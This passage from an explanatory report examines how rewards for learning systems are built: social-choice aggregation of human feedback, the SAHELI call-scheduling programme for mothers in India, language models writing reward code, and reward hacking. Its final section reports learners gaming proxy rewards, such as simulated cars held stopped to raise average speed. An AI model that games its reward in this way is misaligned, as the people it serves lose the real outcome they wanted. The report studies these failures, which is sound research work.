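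The outcome also depends on who votes. Koster and colleagues recruited people in Britain and the United States through crowdsourcing platforms and recorded no personal information, so nobody can check how well the voters represented a wider population. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest choosing a representative panel, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting everyone affected elect representatives. Some of those affected, such as small children, would need others to speak for them.

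Voters can also act strategically. Koster and colleagues prevented this in the election by making each rule's chance of being played again equal to its share of the four votes. A vote for the rule a player prefers therefore always raises that rule's chance by 25 percentage points. Strategic play during training is harder to prevent. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will shape the planner may try to influence it. For example, rich players could hold back coins whenever a rule gives them less than they want, until the virtual players have learned to do the same.

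Tacchetti and colleagues also call training on votes a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. Players learned about each rule from what they earned under it, without hearing it explained. Their votes show how much they liked their own results, and they might have voted differently after hearing the other players' side. Koster and colleagues reply that the method is for developing proposals, and that elected representatives should decide what to put into practice. A parliament could then reject a bad proposal, but the planner would still be learning from votes cast without debate.

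### Chatbot ratings and the Borda count

In learning from human feedback, the reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). The company fits these scores to people's choices between pairs of answers to the same question, on the assumption that

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The model has no information about who made each choice, so it treats disagreement as random error around a shared opinion.

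Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, the scores rank answers by *Borda count*, an old voting rule that here means the share of comparisons an answer wins against all the others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, no small change to any one score makes the data more probable. Calculus shows that this happens only when each answer's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. An answer's predicted share always rises with its score, so an answer that wins more comparisons must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so in practice the match is approximate.

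Conitzer and colleagues use 23 voters to show how much the rule matters.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If everyone compares every pair, C wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20. A reward model fitted to these choices would score C highest, although 13 of the 23 people prefer B to C. An instant-runoff election would eliminate C, which has the fewest first choices, and A would then beat B by 12 votes to 11. A third method uses the majority winner of each pair. The majorities form a circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), so the method drops the narrowest, A's win over B, and B wins. A company that fits a reward model has in effect picked the first of these three respectable methods.

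According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers with both strong supporters and strong opponents. That can be useful in a public service, but critics say it rewards bland answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Many companies keep only the majority's choice between each pair of answers before fitting the reward model. The scores then rank answers by how many of these pairings they win, and in the example all three answers tie.

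Halpern and colleagues also warn about near-duplicates, which are common because a language model often produces the same answer in different words. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of C to the example, and people are evenly split between C and the paraphrase. B now wins 37 of its 69 comparisons and C wins 36.5, so B comes first even though nobody has changed their mind.

People can also exploit the rule. If two of the nine people who favour B falsely say that they prefer A to C, C drops to 23 wins and B comes first with 24. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters may have a reason to misreport their preferences. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) present a model in which pooled feedback has the same effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that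 person's choice. If raters' honest choices always match their preferences, none of them can gain by lying. The two results differ because they assume different uses of the scores. Lying can help a rater when the system always gives the top-scoring answer, but not when it chooses between two answers with the probabilities that people's choices imply.

### Strong and weak preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate another problem with a chatbot that advises school students on college applications. It could mention the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot spends time on the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units because they can now afford college. (The utilities are invented.) Mentioning the grant changes average utility by

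0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2

so a utilitarian would mention it. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, and the reward model gives that answer the higher score, by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The gap would be the same if the grant were worth 2,000 units to each low-income student, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers and not by how much.

Pooling sometimes gives the utilitarian ranking by average utility, for instance when people's disagreements are similar random variations around each answer's average. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover that ranking. They also note that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A company that asked people how strongly they felt would also have to trust them not to exaggerate.

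Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, study choices that are partly random. A person with a weak preference for an answer picks it only slightly more than half the time, while a person with a strong preference almost always picks it. Under certain assumptions about the data, standard fitting gives more weight to people whose choices are less predictable, so the people with the strongest preferences have the least influence.

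Aouad and colleagues propose a different fitting method that uses only which answer the majority prefers in each pair. With simulated people based on real ones, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The method is guaranteed to rank options correctly only if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Their opening example, in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly oppose it, doesn't meet this condition. Slightly more than half of all choices still favour that option, so the new method would also pick it.

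### Keeping disagreement visible

Conitzer and colleagues argue that companies should choose their aggregation method openly, using *social choice theory*, the study of how groups can combine their members' views. They expect this to produce fairer systems that more people accept, and to catch more factual errors, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. A chatbot built this way could list several answers that together represent the voters, instead of a single best one, or vary its reply to a contested question so that one side does not always win. Some companies already use a second language model to judge answers against a list of principles written by people, called a constitution, and they have to decide who writes it.

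Voting theory does not transfer perfectly to chatbots. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports an objection by Dai and Fleisig (2024) that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce endless answers, and it changes as the company collects more data. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model has to generalise from a few raters' views on a few questions to everyone else and all other questions. Even a reward model that combines views fairly may not produce a chatbot that treats people fairly.

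Research on *pluralistic alignment* aims to build systems that respect lasting differences in values. Some researchers want answers that present several views, or a chatbot that can adopt a particular view on request. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies how to reach one policy for everybody. In its example, half the population gives options A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. The pooled comparisons are evenly split on every pair, so a reward model can't identify B as the compromise. If the company records which group each person belongs to, it can fit two reward models and combine them with an explicit welfare function. B then scores highest on both Nash and egalitarian welfare, although the utilitarian average is ½ for all three options. The paper assumes that the groups are known and that people report honestly.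 The company would still have to decide which groups to recognise and how much each should count.

If nobody recorded the groups, a reward model can at least show where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. In their data, some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. With the new model, this fell to 13% when answers were compared by the bottom of their ranges. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

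Wojtowicz and colleagues add a minimum level of welfare for every person, much like the constraints that can protect rights. The system maximises total welfare as long as nobody falls below the minimum, which is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who otherwise would. The researchers tested the idea on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 people, both pooled feedback and a utilitarian system left some people worse off than random choices would have. The minimum protected them, but average welfare fell as the researchers raised it, mainly because accommodating the preferences of a small number of people greatly reduced everyone else's welfare. These calculations assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a few measured features, so the protection may not cover anything those features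 leave out.

### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods assume that a system should give people what they prefer. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues reject this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, and that preferences leave out much of what they are built from. Two clients of an employment service might both prefer a job placement to a training course, one because she likes the work and the other because she can't pay her rent while she studies. A grant would change only the second client's choice, but a reward model fitted to their choices can't distinguish the two clients. People who have been out of work for years may also come to expect little, and rate poor help highly.

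Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. For example, an employment adviser has a duty to tell clients about a grant they qualify for, even if most clients would prefer a shorter answer. Such a standard solves the Pell Grant problem without measuring anyone's utility, and clients can cite it when the system fails them.

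People will disagree about the standards too. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution is a product of combining preferences. Negotiation differs from just combining preferences because the parties can give reasons and change their minds, but it can favour those with the most time or bargaining power. To train a system on a standard such as "give clients the information they need", the service would still need people or another model to judge whether each of thousands of answers meets it, and those judgements would again be a proxy reward.

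## Turning a health outcome into a measurable reward

People can rate a chatbot's answer within seconds of reading it, but health advice to a pregnant woman may take months or years to make a difference, and somebody then has to measure that difference. Health programmes that use a learning system therefore usually reward it for something they can observe sooner.

The Indian non-profit ARMMAN runs a programme called mMitra, which sends expectant and new mothers a short recorded voice message every week until a year after the birth, matched to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. A phone call from a health worker can bring some back, but ARMMAN has too few health workers to call everyone who stops listening. In April 2022 it began using a system called SAHELI to choose whom to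 call each week. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) say in *Decisions and Deployment* that the system had benefited more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in summer 2025.

SAHELI estimates from past records how women respond to calls, then plans the calls that should bring the highest return. It does not experiment on the women as an ordinary reinforcement learner would, but the reward has the same role as in the earlier examples.

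### From health to thirty seconds of listening

The true objective is healthier mothers and children, but the reward is one point for each woman who is *engaged* in a given week. A woman counts as engaged if she listens to at least one message, which lasts a minute on average, for more than 30 seconds.

Telephone records supply this number every week, for every woman, at almost no cost. But listening improves a woman's health only if she hears the useful part of the message, remembers it and acts on it, for instance by getting iron tablets, and the tablets then help her. The reward is the same whether she hangs up after 31 seconds or plays the whole message to her family, and whether the advice is new to her or she has known it since her first child.

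### The value of a call

The researchers treat the choice of whom to call as a *restless multi-armed bandit*. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and can pull only a few arms at a time. Here each woman is an arm and each call is a pull. The bandit is "restless" because women start and stop listening even when nobody calls them. The model describes each woman with four probabilities, which give her chance of being engaged next week depending on whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call.

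Finding the best plan for thousands of women at once is computationally intractable, so SAHELI uses a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle published in 1988. It treats each woman separately and adds a hypothetical bonus for every week in which the planner does not call her. A useful call is still worth making if the bonus is tiny, but not if it is large. The bonus at which calling and not calling are equally good is her *Whittle index*. Each week, health workers call as many women as they have time for, starting with those who have the highest indices.

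The index has a simple formula if we assume that calls make no difference to women who are already engaged. For a woman who is not engaged, let p be her chance of returning by next week without a call and q her chance with one. Let r be her chance of staying engaged from one week to the next once she has returned. Being engaged is worth one point now, and it also makes her more likely to be engaged next week. With discount factor γ, its total value D therefore satisfies

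D = 1 + γ(r − p)D

A call raises her chance of being engaged next week by q − p, so it is worth γ(q − p)D. Setting the bonus equal to this gives

W = γ(q − p) / (1 − γ(r − p))

The table applies the formula to four invented women, with a weekly discount factor of 0.9.

| Woman | Returns without a call (p) | Returns with a call (q) | Stays engaged (r) | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5% | 45% | 85% | 1.29 |
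| Deepa | 5% | 45% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Bina | 60% | 70% | 90% | 0.12 |
| Chitra | 2% | 7% | 50% | 0.08 |

A call is as likely to bring back Asha as Deepa, but Asha keeps listening afterwards, so her index is about three times as high. A rule based only on the following week would score them equally. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated such a rule in a population designed to expose this weakness, and the rule did worse than calling women at random.

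### Who gets a call

Bina has a low index because she will probably return on her own, without a call. Chitra has a low index because calls rarely help her, perhaps because her husband takes the phone to work. Chitra may well need the health advice more than anyone else in the table, but she is last on the list. The system maximises the total number of engaged weeks, so its welfare function is a utilitarian sum in which a week of listening is worth the same for every woman.

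In the first week of Mate and colleagues' field study, the system gave all its calls to women who were not engaged, and all of them came from just four of the 40 groups into which the researchers had sorted the women. The researchers used groups because nobody stays in the programme long enough for them to estimate her four probabilities individually. They formed the groups from the records of 4,238 earlier participants, based on how the women's listening changed without calls, and then predicted each new woman's group from details such as her age, education and income. The system can therefore pass over a woman because calls did little for other women like her.

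Some women cannot get a call, whatever their index. In the *Beyond Listenership* trial (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), a woman was eligible only if she had answered a message in the previous four weeks, which showed that her number still worked. Health workers also called each woman no more than once, because ARMMAN discourages repeated calls to women whose listening does not change. Both rules are sensible, but they exclude women who have stopped listening to the messages completely.

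It is hard to check whether the lists disadvantage particular communities. According to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, so the researchers tested for fairness using income and education instead.

### Effects on engagement

Mate and colleagues' study began in April 2021 and lasted seven weeks. They divided 23,003 women at random into three groups of almost equal size. In the first group, health workers called about 225 women a week, chosen by Whittle index. In the second, they called the same number in order of enrolment. ARMMAN did not initiate calls to the third group, but women in every group could request a call.

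In the third group, engagement fell below its starting level by a total of 1,944 woman-weeks. The index group lost 622 (32%) fewer, and the enrolment-order group lost 101 (5%) fewer. The index group's gain averages about 0.4 extra weeks of engagement per call, though calls in the last weeks had little time to take effect.

The difference between the index group and the group without calls was statistically significant (p = 0.044). The difference between the index group and the enrolment-order group was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.098), although Mate and colleagues count it as significant at 10%. The evidence that the calls worked is therefore stronger than the evidence that they worked because women were chosen by index.

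*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) reports that researchers trained the model for a January 2022 study on data from the 2021 study, and the model for a May 2022 study on data from January. They also changed the training objective. The original two-stage method predicted women's behaviour as accurately as possible and then calculated the indices. *Decision-focused learning* instead adjusts the predictions to raise the reward that the resulting calls would have earned in past data, because errors about women who would never be chosen for a call do no harm. In a six-week trial with 9,000 women, Verma and colleagues report that the new method reduced lost engagement by 31% compared with no calls, while the two-stage method reduced it by 10%.

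### Testing whether listening improves health

All these trials measured success by listening, the proxy for health. If extra listening does not improve health, a better way to increase it does little for mothers. Earlier studies had found that women who received mMitra's messages knew more about infant care. However, the benefit of receiving the programme at all may differ from the benefit of the few extra messages a woman hears because a health worker rang her.

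*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) made the first attempt to measure the latter, with 60,464 women who registered in late 2022. Calls raised listening by an average of 7.4 seconds per message over the next twelve messages. The researchers later surveyed women with little schooling, a low income or no phone of their own. Their main comparison used 218 pairs of women, and in each pair the woman who received a call had afterwards risen in the ranking of listeners. The difference in total survey score was not significant (p = 0.13), even though this selection favours the calls. Women who start listening more may be more interested in health, and the control-group women paired with them were not chosen for the same sign of interest. When the researchers included everyone, the differences were smaller.

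*Beyond Listenership* describes a better-designed follow-up, in which the researchers randomly assigned 34,453 women to an intervention or control group. In early 2024, health workers called only the women whom the system picked from the intervention group. The system also picked women from the control group, but no one called them, so the researchers could compare women whom it would have treated alike. Interviewers who did not know which group a woman belonged to then asked about her knowledge and habits after the birth. Three questions stood out in the first two of the three cohorts.

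| Question | Score without calls | Score with calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby's weight at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The paper lists results for 22 questions, and even if calls had no effect on any of them, we would expect about two to reach a p-value below 0.1 by chance. None of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for testing that many questions. The third cohort showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that its women already listened so much that listening a little more made no difference. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

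The researchers treat the question about birth weight as a test of knowledge, but the answers they scored as correct were "2.5" and "more than 2.5", and 2.5 kilograms is the usual threshold for a healthy weight. A mother who accurately reported a baby of 2.2 kilograms would apparently have scored nothing. About 99% of women in both groups said they knew their baby's weight, so the higher score could mean that the babies were heavier. That would matter more than better recall, but a survey of this kind cannot establish it.

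Another problem is that the treated group included only women who had answered the health worker's call, while the control group included women who might not have answered one. The researchers matched women by Whittle index, but two women with the same index can differ in how likely they are to answer the phone. Both groups had to answer the survey call, which reduces the bias but may not remove it.

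The trial supports the claim that calls may have led more women to keep taking supplements, which is more modest than Verma and colleagues' conclusion that increased engagement "translates directly" into better health behaviour. The trial did not measure illness or deaths. It also had no group in which health workers called randomly chosen women, so it could not test the assumption behind SAHELI's rankings, that the women whose listening improves most are also those whose health would gain most.

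### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Even a programme that wanted to reward health directly would have to wait for the results. Statisticians have a partial remedy called a *surrogate index*, which combines several early indicators into a prediction of a late outcome. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out the method in 2019. Using old records, the researcher first estimates h(S), the average late outcome among people with early indicators S. In a new trial, the estimated long-term effect is then

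average h(S) with the programme − average h(S) without it

In a hypothetical case, old records show that 50% of regular listeners take iron three months after giving birth, compared with 30% of other women. A new trial finds that calls raise the share of women who listen regularly from 40% to 50%. Because an extra tenth of the women become regular listeners, the predicted effect is a tenth of the 20-point gap, or 2 more women in every hundred taking iron. The programme can make this estimate before any woman in the trial gives birth.

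The main assumption is that once we know the early indicators, knowing whether a woman received a call doesn't help predict the late outcome. This fails if the health worker mentions iron tablets on the phone, because the call can then affect the outcome other than through listening. It also fails if conscientious women both listen more and take more iron, because the 20-point gap then partly reflects their conscientiousness, which a call does not change. The old relationship between the early indicators and the late outcome must also still hold in the new trial, which it may not if, say, clinics have since run out of tablets.

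Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, a case similar to the employment service. Employment in the first year and a half was a good predictor of the programme's effect over nine years. In a famous counterexample from medicine, doctors in the 1980s gave heart patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict death. A trial then found that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

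If a programme acts on predictions, there is a limit to how much welfare it can lose through prediction errors. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies a planner who selects people by their predicted gain in welfare, possibly combined with a second objective such as profit. When welfare is the only objective, the average loss from using predictions instead of true gains is at most the average size of the prediction error. This result assumes that total welfare is the sum of individual gains and that the planner can select as many people as it likes. To use the bound, a programme must know how large its errors are, so it still has to measure true outcomes for some people.

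### From a stated priority to reward code

Every woman's listening counts equally under the default reward, but ARMMAN's staff may want to put some groups first, such as women on low incomes. The obvious way is to give more points when those women are engaged. A woman's Whittle index rises in proportion to her points, so tripling Chitra's reward raises her index from 0.08 to 0.24, which moves her ahead of Bina but not Deepa. She would need more than five times the standard reward to overtake Deepa and about sixteen times to overtake Asha, and staff would struggle to guess such numbers.

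*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a large language model to write the reward function. A health worker writes an instruction in ordinary words. The language model receives it with a list of the recorded characteristics and writes several reward functions as computer code. A simulator then works out how engagement would be distributed by age, income and education under each one. The language model picks the function whose results best fit the instruction, and that function's code serves as an example for the next round.

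People can read the code, which makes errors easier to find. The appendix of a follow-up paper, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues' *Balancing Act* (2024), gives an example where the instruction is to focus on young mothers. The code given as the model's answer rewards engagement only among women whose schooling ended between the sixth and ninth grades, apparently because the model used the wrong item from the list. A programmer could spot this quickly, but a health worker who had asked for help with young mothers probably could not.

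### When priorities conflict

Health workers may ask to prioritise both low-income women and older women, but there are too few calls to satisfy both requests fully. *Balancing Act* found that the language model sometimes chose a reward that strongly favoured one group, or one that was worse for both groups than another candidate it had written.

In the paper's *Social Choice Language Model*, the language model writes candidate rewards but does not choose among them. Each candidate receives a score for how well it serves each stated priority, usually from a simulation. The user selects a welfare function to combine these scores, and the candidate with the highest combined score wins. The options are the usual sum, product and minimum, applied to priorities instead of people. If every score is within 10% of its true value (strictly, between 0.9 times the value and the value divided by 0.9),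 the winner's welfare is at most 19% below that of the best candidate.

The researchers tested the method in simulations of 2,100 women over twelve weeks, with 210 calls a week. The women's characteristics and their behaviour without calls came from ARMMAN's data. Real calls were too rare to give reliable estimates of their effects, so the researchers used invented values. In each test, they asked the method to prioritise two groups, such as women with low incomes and older women. The table shows how engagement changed compared with the default reward.

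| Who or what picks the reward | Sum of the two groups' changes | Change for the group that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Sum of scores | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Product of scores | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Minimum score | +11.5% | +2.1% |

All three welfare functions did better than the language model. Surprisingly, choosing by the minimum halved the combined gain without helping the group that did worse. But "low income" in these figures means only the lowest income bracket. If it means the lowest three brackets, and age and education are treated similarly, every method produces a combined loss, and choosing by the minimum produces the smallest. A health worker who asked to prioritise poor women could easily get a reward that helped the very poorest while harming others she also had in mind.

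Prioritising some women can also affect women the instruction doesn't mention. In one test, an instruction to favour low-income women reduced engagement among highly educated women. The researchers therefore let users add a goal of keeping other distributions unchanged. With this goal, the Social Choice Language Model reduced unintended shifts by about two-thirds, from 0.316 to 0.099 on a measure of how much of a distribution has moved, and the prioritised groups gained slightly more than before. When the researchers just asked the language model to avoid such shifts, the shifts shrank only from 0.302 to 0.276, and the prioritised groups lost their gains.

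Favouring some groups also reduced total engagement, by 5.4% when the welfare function included only the stated priorities and by 3.9% when it included the total as well. A programme could reasonably accept this loss in order to depart from the utilitarian default. The method lets staff see the loss before they choose, much as a portfolio of policies does.

The researchers invented the effects of calls, so these percentages do not predict what would happen to real mothers. They also wrote the priorities themselves from a template, so the experiments did not test whether health workers can express what they want. Verma and colleagues mention steering by language model as a recent line of research in their 2026 account of the project, but report no field trial of it.

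### Recording and revising the objective

Staff who can change a reward with one sentence also need a record of what they changed and why. Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed a format for this in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A Reward Report states what the designers want the system to achieve, how they chose the reward, which people and institutions the system affects, and how the operators will look for harmful effects. Unlike most documentation of AI models, operators are meant to update it while the system is running. They log each revision and state in advance what would make them review the objective.

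Evidence that operators have adopted the format is hard to find. Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports on existing systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and a film recommender. These samples show that the format is workable, but not that anyone relies on it. Verma and colleagues do not cite the proposal in their account of SAHELI, but they record much of what a Reward Report would contain, including how the system defines engagement and how the researchers changed its training.

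They do not say what result would have led ARMMAN to change the reward. SAHELI had been choosing calls for about two years when the first survey of health knowledge appeared in 2024. A Reward Report from 2022 could have stated that the reward assumed a link between listening and health, set a date for testing that link, and said what staff would do if the test was inconclusive, such as calling some women at random to find out whose health benefits most.

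## How optimisation exploits a proxy, and what limits the damage

SAHELI's designers assumed that women who listen more will be healthier. Such an assumption can be correct when designers choose the proxy, but it can become wrong later because the learner raises the proxy well beyond the range in which anyone has observed it.

In an invented example, a clinic has ten staff hours a day. It spends v hours on visits, which the health authority counts, and the other f hours on following up with patients, which nobody counts. Visits do little good without follow-up, and follow-up requires visits, so suppose the true value to patients is √(v × f). A learning system divides the hours between the two, and its reward is v.

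| Hours of visits (the reward) | Hours of follow-up | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Up to five hours of visits, the reward and the true value rise together. A manager who evaluated the system at that point would find more visits and healthier patients, and might reasonably conclude that the reward works. Beyond five hours, each extra hour of visits does patients more harm through lost follow-up than it does them good. At ten hours, the reward reaches its maximum, but the clinic no longer benefits its patients.

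Random error makes a proxy misleading in a milder way. Suppose a score P is the true value T plus an independent error N, all measured from their averages and all with bell-shaped distributions. The expected true value of something with score P is then

P × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(N))

where Var is the variance. If error accounts for half the variance in scores, a clinic that scores ten points above average is really about five points better. Whoever picks the top scorer will be disappointed, but will still have made the best available choice. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who listed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018, separate this case from those in which the relationship itself breaks down at extreme values. The health authority counts visits exactly, so all the harm in the example comes from what the count leaves out.

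### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with several attributes that people value and a reward that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. They prove that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. For example, if a clinic's system is rewarded for visits but not for follow-up, it can score higher by moving time to visits as long as any follow-up time remains, so the optimisation cannot settle until none is left.

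This need not be bad. If the true value were v + 0.1f, ten hours of visits would be the best plan. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit. First, roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as it grows. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the reward must be able to get sufficiently bad. Under these conditions, a system that keeps optimising a fixed, incomplete reward eventually pushes people's well-being below any given level. The clinic cannot do less than zero hours of follow-up, so the most it can lose is what the follow-up was worth to begin with. A system that ignored, say, the clinic's debts could do much more damage.

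People can revise a reward instead of keeping it fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this doesn't help if the system might destroy a lot of follow-up for a tiny gain in visits, because the only safe response is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the system wastes nothing. The managers should then reward whatever currently adds most value for the resources it uses. At two hours of visits, more visiting adds value at a rate of 1 per hour and more follow-up at a rate of 0.25, so the managers should reward visits. At eight hours the rates are reversed, and they should reward follow-up. If they revise the reward often enough to keep up with the system, the true value keeps rising until the two rates are equal, at five hours each. But to know these rates, the managers must already know a good deal about the true objective, and they usually don't.

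### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the proxy and under the *true reward*, the number that would express the true objective if someone could compute it. The clinic's reward is hackable because increasing visits from five hours to eight raises J₁ and lowers J₂.

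Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot. Cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth one point per room, but the proxy doesn't count the kitchen. This omission is harmless if the robot can't randomise, because no change of policy then raises the proxy reward while lowering the true value. Randomising makes such a change possible. Cleaning the attic and kitchen is worth 2 points and earns a proxy reward of 1. Cleaning the attic, and the bedroom only if a coin lands heads, is worth 1.5 points on average and earns an average proxy reward of 1.5. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but cleans fewer rooms on average.

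Something similar happens in general, because returns change smoothly as a policy's probabilities change. If two rewards trade outcomes against each other at even slightly different rates, some small adjustment to the policy will raise one return and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is available, including those that randomise, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. So unless a designer already has a perfect substitute for the true reward, no useful proxy is safe in this sense. This remains true if the designer considers only policies that score near the top of the proxy, or only those that rarely randomise.

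The result changes for a finite list of policies, such as the small portfolios that officials might choose from. For any true reward, there is always an informative proxy that differs from it and is still unhackable. The proxy that officials actually have may not be one of these, so they would need to check it against the list.

A hackable proxy may never cause trouble. The definition requires only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to find it. It also counts policies that would do enormous good but score badly. Skalse and colleagues note that a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue doing so. They acknowledge that hackability far from guarantees hacking, and that developers had usually avoided it so far. They advise using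 learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

Marklund and colleagues also criticise much of the theory for measuring performance against the best possible policy, because a system can fall short of the best without doing harm. They propose comparing a system with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. If the clinic's staff used to spend one hour on visits, the true value was 3. A system that moves them to eight hours overshoots the best plan but still raises the true value to 4, leaving patients better off. If the staff already spent five hours, the same system does harm.

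To judge how serious a harm is, Marklund and colleagues add another reference point, the value of a world whose condition is unrelated to what people want. A system that brought about such a world would have undone the benefits of past human effort, whereas a robot that knocks over a vase does far less harm.

### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

According to Skalse and colleagues, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was the first peer-reviewed work specifically on reward hacking. Pan and colleagues used simulators of road traffic, the Covid-19 pandemic and a diabetic patient's blood glucose, along with the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward and at least one faulty proxy, trained learners of increasing size on the proxy, and then scored them on the true reward.

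Of the nine proxies, some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong concept, and one measured the right thing in too few places.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Type of fault | Did true reward fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration costs too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Changing lanes costs too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
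| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health counts too little | Weights | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost doesn't count | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weights | No | No |
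| Riverraid | Shooting carries a penalty | Concept | No | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger learners got less true reward. This happened in three of the four cases where the proxy measured the wrong concept, but in only one of the four where it used the wrong weights. The difference makes some sense, since a consideration with too little weight still affects the reward, but nine cases are too few to establish a pattern. Pan and colleagues also designed the faults themselves, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of real proxies would fail.

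In the traffic simulator, the learner drives a few automated cars among simulated human drivers, and some cars have to join a highway from a side road. The true reward includes short commuting times, which the proxy replaces with average speed. Smaller learners merge their cars, which slows the highway traffic slightly, but larger ones keep their cars stopped on the side road. The many cars on the highway then don't have to brake for merging cars, so average speed rises, but the passengers on the side road never finish their commutes.

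The pandemic simulator uses data from Austin, Texas. Each day the learner receives test results and tightens, loosens or keeps the current five-level restrictions. The proxy covers public health and the economy, and the true reward also includes the political damage restrictions cause. Larger learners tighten the rules much earlier, before hospitals show signs of an outbreak. They keep both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but they impose strict rules when the public can see little reason for them.

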